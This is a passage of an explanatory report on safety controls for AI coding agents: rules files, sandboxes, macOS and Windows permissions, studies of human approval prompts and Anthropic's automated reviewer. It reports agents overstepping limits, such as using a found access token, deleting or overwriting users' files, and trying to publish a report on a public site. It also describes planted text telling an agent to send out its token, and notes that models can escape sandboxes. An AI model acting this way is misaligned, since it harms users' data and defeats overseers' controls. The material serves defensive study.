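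Dhuri also tested three of the agents in four situations that could tempt them to break a rule. In the first, a service refused the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have worked. In the second, a powerful access token was available for use with a destructive command. In the third, planted text contained an instruction to send the agent's token elsewhere, and in the fourth, a project file recommended an invented software package. For each test, the rules file included a line forbidding the action. In the first three, Dhuri also placed a gate in front of the service, a simple filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

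With the gate in place, agents tried a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the file and in 2 of 45 with it. All five runs were OpenCode's, and the gate blocked every request. With so few attempts, the difference between three and two is not meaningful. Each combination of file and temptation had only 15 runs, too few to draw a conclusion under Dhuri's own criteria.

Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file groups both with and without the gate, but because of an error in the run script, they ran only with it. The study therefore didn't measure how often forbidden requests from those groups would have reached the service without the gate. Only the neutral-file group ran without it, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, although the service itself refused three of them.

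The file may have had some influence in one test. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt. But the file did not make agents more likely to check with a person before the destructive action. They asked in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without.

The file also unexpectedly lowered Codex's score on hidden tests of its work from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. One line in the file required a special key for requests that a program might send twice. Codex applied this rule to parts of the projects where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests then failed. Dhuri accepts that this was a defensible reading of the file. The same line produced different behaviour in different agents, which is a serious drawback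 in a file that a team relies on as a control.

Dhuri's results don't show that rules files are useless for safety, and the study did not test permission prompts. The gate's perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance and could list them. A deny rule likewise holds regardless of how the model interprets its instructions, but only for actions that someone has described in a form the harness can recognise.

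## Operating-system accounts, folder consent and sandboxes

The operating system handles every attempt to open, change or delete a file, so it can block an attempt by any program without anyone having to describe dangerous commands in advance. Normally it blocks very little, because the agent runs under the user's own account. Operating systems can limit the agent's access by giving it a separate account, by requiring the user's consent before an application opens certain folders, or by sandboxing the processes the agent starts.

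### A separate account for the agent

Microsoft treats Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and works on files in Windows, as another user of the computer. The agent starts with few rights, and the computer's owner shares particular files with it and can withdraw access later. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) compares this to sharing files with family or coworkers.

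Microsoft's agent workspace gives an agent a standard account, without administrator rights, and a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the user can do something else while the agent works. Windows checks the agent's requests against access control lists, which record what each account may do with a file or folder. If a folder's list allows access only to the user and the machine's administrators, the agent can't open the folder until Windows adds the agent's account to the list. The separate account also lets Windows attribute an accidental deletion to the agent rather than to the user.

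The main exception covers six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent can request read and write access to them. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. Windows Latest reported that the documentation had earlier implied that agents would get access to these folders automatically once the feature was on. Microsoft added the consent step to the page on 5 December 2025, after Windows Latest asked about it.

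Windows Latest also reported that the consent covers all six folders or none. A user who wants an agent to sort her music must also let it read and change her documents and photographs. Many home users keep nearly everything they would hate to lose in those six folders. The account still protects the rest of the user's profile, where programs keep their settings and login keys, and it keeps the agent from changing system files. But it would have done little to protect the Davidov family's photographs on a Windows PC, because the consent an agent needs to tidy the Desktop folder also gives it access to Pictures.

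Agents can also open any folder that all signed-in accounts can open, and by default they can use any application installed for all users. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the computer.

Agent workspace appears to have remained in preview in 2026. Microsoft began offering it in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows. That rollout excluded the European Economic Area, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025). The support page still describes the feature as experimental, and its last dated update is from December 2025.

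Microsoft has since built the idea into a broader product, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview in June with two kinds of isolation. Session isolation, like the agent workspace, gives the agent its own session and account. Process isolation is a lighter sandbox within the user's environment. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because it responds faster.

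MXC became generally available in October, according to Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026). Microsoft said at the time that support for distinguishing agents from users through Entra, its identity service, would follow "soon". *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) describes plans for managing process containers but doesn't mention separate-account sessions. So a year after Microsoft announced the agent workspace, the sandbox was generally available, but separate accounts may still have been in preview.

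Codex and GitHub Copilot already support MXC, and Millward lists Claude Code among the agents that Microsoft expects will add support. An agent that a user starts from an ordinary Windows terminal still runs with her rights unless its harness supports MXC or she sets up some other isolation.

### Folder consent on macOS

macOS leaves the agent in the user's account and prompts the user for consent separately for each application. Its Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) system produces these prompts, including the familiar message that an app would like to access files in the Documents folder.

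The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the locations that TCC protected in macOS Tahoe, the 2025 release, including Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive, other companies' cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. A broader setting, Full Disk Access, gives a program access to protected data across the disk. To reach protected files, a program needs ordinary file permissions as well as either kind of consent. Project folders elsewhere in the user's home directory are not on the list, so an agent can usually work there without triggering a TCC prompt.

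With ordinary applications, macOS can often infer consent from the user's actions. When the user picks a document in the Open dialog, drags it onto an app or double-clicks it, macOS allows access to that document without asking (The Eclectic Light Company, *Privacy*, 2026). A word processor may therefore never need access to the whole Documents folder. A command-line agent chooses files itself, so macOS has no user action from which to infer consent, and the agent needs standing access to the folder.

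Command-line programs have no window in which to show a prompt, so TCC traces the chain of processes back to a responsible application and applies that application's privacy settings. For most commands a user runs in Terminal, the responsible application is Terminal.

Suppose a user starts an agent in Terminal and asks it to sort her Documents folder. macOS asks whether Terminal may open the folder, and she agrees with only this task in mind. Her consent covers the agent, any script it writes, and most other programs she later starts from Terminal. In *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer was surprised that macOS did not ask about an application he had started from Terminal, because Terminal already had access to Documents. Full Disk Access works the same way. If the user once gave it to Terminal for a backup script, she also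 gave it to every agent she later runs there.

*The curious case of the responsible process*, an article by the programming-tools company Qt, describes an exception in which one program starts another in a way that makes the new process responsible for its own permissions. The user can then give consent to the new program alone, which is closer to what someone using agents would want.

In the post *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a developer reports that the Claude agent inside Xcode, Apple's programming application, triggered its own permission prompt for the Desktop folder, although Xcode's regular assistant could already read files there. He says he refused by accident and then couldn't reverse the refusal because the agent did not appear in the relevant settings.

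Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3, whose second beta appeared in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that Apple was concerned some developers were using the setting in ways that exposed files, emails and messages without users fully understanding the risk. Apple said more capable and autonomous agents would make this worse. In the beta, users can restrict an app to chosen folders and can also require it to ask each time.

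The beta also makes full access harder to grant. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders", according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). To grant full access, the user must choose to bypass the system's protections, confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. Apple is offering backup software a way to keep the older, shorter procedure.

For an agent in Terminal, the change lets a user grant access to two folders instead of the whole disk. The agent still has the same access as her own commands, because both depend on Terminal's settings. She could run the agent in a second terminal application and give that application less access. She would also need to check the access she has already granted, because the new choices apply only to new requests, and a Terminal that already has Full Disk Access keeps it.

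Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that an application still can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones it has received. A harness therefore can't request only the folder for the current task. It has to send the user to System Settings with instructions and rely on them to choose correctly. Tsai also wants a read-only option, which the beta lacks. Without one, an agent that only needs to search a folder of contracts for a name would also get permission to change and delete the contracts.

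### How sandboxes restrict a command

When the harness starts a shell inside a sandbox, any programs the shell starts inherit its limits, so the agent can't escape those limits by switching from `rm` to Python. The user's programs outside the sandbox keep their normal rights.

Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up access that its account would otherwise have. After the process restricts itself to certain folders, the kernel refuses its requests for anything else. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, builds a restricted view of the file system before the command starts. It can leave out the user's mail archive and include a folder of program settings as read-only. Apple's sandbox uses a profile, a list of permitted and forbidden operations that the harness supplies when it starts the command.

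These rules can be much finer-grained than folder consent. In Microsoft's example, an agent updating a website needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but should not change that configuration. The agent might still try to change it if it decided that was the quickest way to finish. A suitable MXC policy would block the attempt regardless of the agent's reasoning.

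A sandbox's policy has to be in place before the command runs. Bubblewrap fixes the visible folders at launch, and Zhong and colleagues note that exposing different ones requires a new sandbox. A running process can tighten its Landlock limits but can't loosen them, so a more permissive policy requires a restart. Apple's profile also applies from launch. This rigidity is useful for security, because if a process could loosen its own limits, any code the agent had just written could do so too.

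Landlock and Bubblewrap are awkward for agents because nobody can fully predict what access an agent will need. When a command tries to access a file that the policy doesn't cover, these tools cannot pause the request while the user decides. The command gets an error and often fails, and someone then has to decide whether to run it again with more access.

### Defaults and fallback prompts

Zhong and colleagues compared agent harnesses and found that Codex and Cursor had sandboxes on by default. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI left it to the user to turn sandboxing on, and OpenCode had no sandbox. On Linux, Codex and Cursor used Landlock, while Claude Code used Bubblewrap. On a Mac, all three used Apple's sandbox.

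Claude Code's choice to leave the sandbox off by default matters more now that many sessions start in auto mode. If the automated reviewer approves a shell command and the user has not turned on the sandbox, the command runs with all of the user's permissions. In Codex's and Cursor's default setups, a reviewer's mistake does less damage as long as the command stays inside the sandbox.

Commands sometimes run outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent tries to install a software package whose installer needs to write to a shared folder outside the project. The sandbox blocks the write, and the installation fails. Codex and Cursor can then ask the user whether to rerun the command without the sandbox. She will probably agree, since the installation is part of what she asked for. The command needed access to only one more folder, but it now has all the permissions of her account, and so does any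 code that the package runs during installation.

Adding that one folder to the policy would be safer. Codex's permission profiles allow this, but the user has to know which folder the installer needs and trust it with access in later sessions too. Millward says that agents that use MXC will be able to explain that missing permissions have stopped a task and, where the system supports it, ask the user or an administrator to act. This will help more if the request identifies the particular file or folder.

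Zhong and colleagues classed 41 of their 290 reports as "sandbox misfit", meaning that the sandbox was too restrictive for the work or left files inside its boundaries exposed.

This number is a poor measure of how often sandboxes help, because when a sandbox stops an agent from deleting a folder outside the project, the user sees an error message and has no loss to report.

Vendors also promote sandboxing as more convenient. When a command can't write outside the project, there is less need to ask the user to approve it. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Cursor reported in early 2026 that agents in its sandbox stopped 40% less often than agents outside it.

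Each figure comes from a company promoting its own feature, and they measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Anthropic's sandbox works twice as well. The baseline has also changed since Anthropic published its figure, when Claude Code asked about most actions by default. Someone who now uses auto mode has fewer prompts for the sandbox to remove, and the better reason to turn on the sandbox is that it limits what can go wrong after a bad approval.

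### What a sandbox leaves open

Even in a sandbox, an agent with enough access to do its job can cause serious damage. If a sandboxed agent clearing out old drafts mistakes a user's signed contracts for drafts, the operating system will let it delete any that are in the project folder. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent deleting project files that its sandbox had left writable.

Finer rules inside the folder can protect some of its contents. Codex's default sandbox makes Git's data read-only, so a command that wipes the rest of a project should leave its committed history intact. This rule would have addressed the loss of Antipov's version history, but not of his uncommitted changes. The drawback is that the agent can't make a commit without permission to leave the sandbox.

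Secrets such as passwords and login keys need separate protection. A policy that blocks writes outside the project may still let commands read login keys elsewhere on the disk, and one that also blocks those reads won't protect a password stored in the project itself. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied describes credentials that leaked because the sandbox had access to them. Blocking the network makes it harder for an agent to send secrets out, but it also stops commands that download software.

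The sandbox can also fail. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape from sandboxes. For riskier work, it plans to offer micro-VMs, small virtual machines that use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the system. These should be harder to escape, but they wouldn't protect a contract that the user had given the agent permission to delete.

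People who favour sandboxes can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a sandbox limits the loss when every other judgement has failed. Even if the model misunderstands the task, the automated reviewer approves the command and the user clicks "allow" without reading it, files outside the writable area should survive. Microsoft argues on similar grounds that an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

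A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have protected the rest of the user's home directory from the command with the misread tilde, even if nobody had spotted the error. Harm often reached beyond the project folder in the 290 reports, so this benefit is substantial, although limits on writing don't prevent leaked secrets.

The cap depends on two of the user's decisions. If she agrees to run a failed command without the sandbox, the cap no longer applies to that command. If she starts the agent in her home directory instead of a project folder, the writable area may include most of the files she wanted the sandbox to protect.

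## How well people judge permission requests

A sandbox limits damage until the user agrees to run a command outside it, and an "ask" rule leaves the decision to the user. Both controls therefore depend on how well the user judges the request. Experimental results vary widely. People refused about one in seven dangerous requests in one experiment and about three in four in another, which gave them better information on the screen.

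### From phone permissions to approval fatigue

The concern that people don't pay attention to permission requests predates software agents. In 2011, Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

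Felt and colleagues treated noticing a warning and understanding it as separate steps, and a warning is useless if either step fails. The two failures need different remedies, because a more prominent warning may get people to look but won't help them understand what the permission allows.

Android users saw one list of permissions per app, while someone working with an agent may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. This adds the problem of approval fatigue, in which people answering more and more prompts "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic describes it. Fatigue is hard to distinguish from poor understanding, because users who have stopped reading and those who never understood the commands both click "allow".

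### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published an experiment on people's attention to agents' permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

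The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. Both caught another 137, and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught from the reviewer's 937 to 943. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. People might look harder at each request if they saw only those the reviewer had already allowed, but these figures give little reason to count on it.

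Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed so many, because more than four in five of those who saw the command early also approved it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to see it late, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers.

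There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was making the case for its own reviewer. The testers had none of their own files at stake and may reasonably have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong in a test environment. Each was shown only one planted command. Anthropic did not publish the commands or the number of harmless prompts that testers refused. It calls the participants professional testers in its article but developers in a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) described on his blog, so it is unclear how well they could read shell commands.

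Willison accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have missed 11% of the commands. He seems right about constant confirmation, because even if people paid three times as much attention to their own projects, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

People approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use of Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate can't prove it.

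Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. A user with perfect judgement would approve 99.5% of them, and a user who never looked would approve 100%. The approval rate barely distinguishes the two users because it depends mostly on how often the agent makes dangerous requests. Real users refuse 3% of prompts, compared with 0.5% for the user with perfect judgement in this example.

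Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject. Users therefore don't accept everything the agent proposes, but a plan is written in ordinary language, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Plans probably also deserve rejection more often than single commands do.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they mostly watch whether the agent is doing what they asked. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This could be because such commands are rare or because developers often miss them.

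A change in the same people's approval rate over time is more informative. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from coding agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

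Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-earned trust. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. The comments are weak evidence of habituation, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

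To separate trust from inattention, a researcher needs to know which requests deserved a refusal.

### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

Yan's experiment met that condition because Yan scripted every request. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for one day. It sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for those goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

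Yan compared three ways of handling the requests. One group approved or refused each action. Another group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

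Every participant faced the same seven overreach actions, so the blocking rates follow from Yan's counts.

| Design | People | Overreach actions (people × 7) | Blocked | Blocking rate | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 238 | 142 | 59.7% | 18.0 |
| Automated reviewer that passes some actions to the user | 44 | 308 | 166 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 35 | 245 | 97 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

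Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment. Excluding them widened the gap with per-action approval to 25.0 points.

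People who could forbid whole categories of action ended up with less protection, mainly because they rarely forbade anything. Most of their 140 rules were "ask", and only 16 were "never". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Choosing "never" would have blocked nothing necessary in that category during the simulated day, but participants couldn't have known that.

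The rules group approved 66.8% of the overreach they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action. Part of this gap may be a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, but they do show that people don't always follow their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, people in the rules group had said what an assistant should never do, yet they approved 24 of the 56 matching overreach actions they were prompted about.

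In the automated reviewer's group, the reviewer had picked out every overreach action, and the instructions told participants that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach actions. Passing doubtful actions to a person therefore does not guarantee that they are stopped, and a shorter list of prompts did not lead to better answers here. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, though, so a shorter list could help in a longer session.

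Yan's strict definition of overreach includes a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome and which 30 of the 34 people in the per-action group approved. Excluding that call, the group blocked 67.6% of the overreach. Deleting the timesheet is closer to the file losses that users report. Twelve of the 34 approved the deletion, although the prompt said it was permanent and nobody had asked the assistant to touch the file.

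### Why Yan's participants did better

In Yan's study, people without a software background who judged each action refused about 60% of the unwanted ones. They also allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing everything. Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of clearly dangerous commands.

The wording of Yan's prompts must have helped. They described an action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved, and kept the tool's technical name behind an icon, so nobody had to work out what a shell command would do.

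The participants also had more reason to expect trouble. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, five of which described something the user hadn't requested. Yan then told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Their only task was to judge requests, in a study that took about 11 minutes, whereas Anthropic's testers were there for a coding study that the prompts interrupted.

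The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. Ordinary work with an agent looks more like Anthropic's test, since dangerous requests are rare and the user is busy with something else. A harness can't do much about either condition, but it can change the wording of the requests.

### What developers say about their own habits

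In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. By type, the share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%).

Developers who said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were almost as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). With groups of about 100 each, that gap could easily be chance. Reviewing code is a different task from approving actions. Developers can read code after the agent has written it, but they have to judge a permission request before the action happens, and the action may leave no trace in the code. For example, a developer could check every line of a new program without learning that the agent had deleted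 a folder.

Inspecting diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, was one reviewing habit that did carry over to permission requests. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs.

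Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more cautious about approving their actions. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show which came first or whether warnings make people careless. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can also be sensible.

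Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked for particular details, such as the file named in the request (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time.

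Deletion made them more cautious. When a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, 76.6% said they checked it more carefully. 69.2% said they were less likely to allow deletion than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee wanted to know why the agent needed to delete something and, if the reason was good, preferred to do it by hand. By contrast, 98.1% were more willing to allow read-only access.

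Users' caution about deletion requests protects their files less than it might, because Codex and Claude Code's "accept edits" mode can delete files inside a project without a prompt.

People may also overstate how carefully they consider permissions. Most phone users whom Felt and colleagues surveyed online said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, where the researchers asked for details, 20% of participants could describe a real case.

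People's confidence in a decision is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but participants knew that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

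Seeing the agent fail openly helped only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so it needs repeating with more. The experiment tested review of finished code rather than permission prompts, but users of both face the same difficulty when an agent has been right several times in a row.

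### Details that improve a decision

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) directly tested the content of permission requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They assigned each of 80 volunteers one of four request designs and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

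| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

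Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The combined statement of the effect may have helped further. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points in its favour, but plausible values ranged from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. People had to work harder with the two fuller designs, where the average workload score was about 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests with the fuller designs.

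Hossain and colleagues tested 20 people per design and didn't register this analysis in advance, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep people alert. Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Expecting unsafe requests may therefore matter as much as what the prompt contains. In everyday use, people are unlikely to catch three in four dangerous commands, even with the fullest design.

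More information can also fail to improve people's decisions. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the combined statement, the same number as with the log. A clearer display is an improvement only if people make better decisions with it, which gains in speed and confidence don't guarantee. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of an interface for following an agent's work, users of the redesigned version were somewhat faster and clearly more confident. Hossain and colleagues cite related work in which a similar gain in speed came with more false confidence.

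The facts in the request also have to be right. A prompt based on the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistakes, as it would have with the Davidov family's photographs. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by taking the facts from a separate program that recorded what the agent had done. In a separate test, that program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses a violation, the user sees a reassuring request with no sign of the problem.

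The most useful details in a permission request for a file operation are probably the names and number of the files it would affect, shown next to the user's original request. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the uninformative prompts showed commands but not their effects on files. Wu and colleagues recommend previewing what an action will change, but they present the benefit as a hypothesis for others to test.

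Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether and how an action can be undone. Practitioners already consider this when they decide, and deleting a file is much less risky when there is a recent backup. None of these experiments tested such a label by itself. The timesheet result is a little discouraging, since 45 of the 107 people (42%) who saw the word "permanently" in a prompt approved the deletion anyway.

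A refusal can also be ambiguous. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. For example, someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder presumably doesn't want it to delete the files inside one by one either.

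## Automated reviewers that approve or block actions

People often approve dangerous requests, so several harness makers now let a second model answer permission requests for the user. Anthropic has published the most detail about how its reviewer works. It introduced the reviewer in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later, the company began making it the default.

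### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

Many tool calls never reach the reviewer. Anthropic divides them into three tiers:

1. Calls that only read or search run immediately, as do calls that match one of the user's narrow allow rules. Deny and ask rules still apply.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without review, except in protected paths such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. The reviewer decides on nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes outside the project.

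Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from automated review because users can check them afterwards through version control, but a folder of contracts usually has no version control. The exemption also prevents the reviewer from catching overwrites inside the project, and overwriting was the most common harm in the incidents and exploits that Zhong and colleagues collected.

The reviewer compares each call it receives with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised the action. According to Anthropic, the block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, discarding uncommitted work, and using a wildcard to delete files from a shared temporary folder. Organisations can change both lists and name the repositories, storage and web domains they trust.

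The reviewer is supposed to judge what a command would do, however it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has the script's text from the earlier tool call, while a permission rule that matches command text does not. But if the script was already in the project, the reviewer may have little more than its name, because the reviewer doesn't receive the contents of files the agent reads.

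Suppose a user in auto mode types "clean up this folder". The agent lists the files without review and then requests `rm old_draft.txt`. The reviewer receives the user's message and the command. One reason to block is that the file existed before the session. Anthropic also says that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches, and the same reasoning would apply to files. But the exceptions include local file operations in the working folder. A model has to weigh these instructions, so the outcome is harder to predict than with a deny rule.

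### What the reviewer doesn't receive

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from the reviewer because they could persuade it to approve an action. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier.

Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of files and web pages, from what the reviewer sees. Attackers plant instructions in that material, and planted text can't directly mislead a reviewer that never receives it. The agent itself still reads these results, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

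Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A reviewer that does not see tool results cannot verify actions that depend on them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer blocks this because the user never named that job. The reviewer could not have confirmed the choice even if the agent had picked the right job, because the evidence is in a tool result.

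Anthropic has since started giving the reviewer the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, so a rule written there can influence what the reviewer blocks as well as what the agent requests. Claude Code also checks the state of the repository before running a command that would discard uncommitted work, and passes the result to the reviewer.

These additions might not have protected Antipov's files. A reviewer would have had the text of the replacement script, but probably no evidence that the old copy contained links into the live project. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer that assesses a command's consequences, in a harness that rolls back any command the reviewer blocks.

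### Two stages and a limit on blocks

The reviewer decides in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The first stage is fast and uses little compute, and the second removes most of the first stage's false alarms.

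When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to try to get around the block. Anthropic describes an incident from its own use in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and the agent then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action.

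When a job runs without a user present, there is no one to prompt. At first, Claude Code ended such a job when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a long job to a few false alarms, but it also lets an agent keep running even if it repeatedly requests dangerous actions.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives its instructions from the first agent as though they came from the user, so they would all look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the instructions before the subagent starts, each action while it works, and its whole record when it finishes.

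### Codex Auto-review and other reviewers

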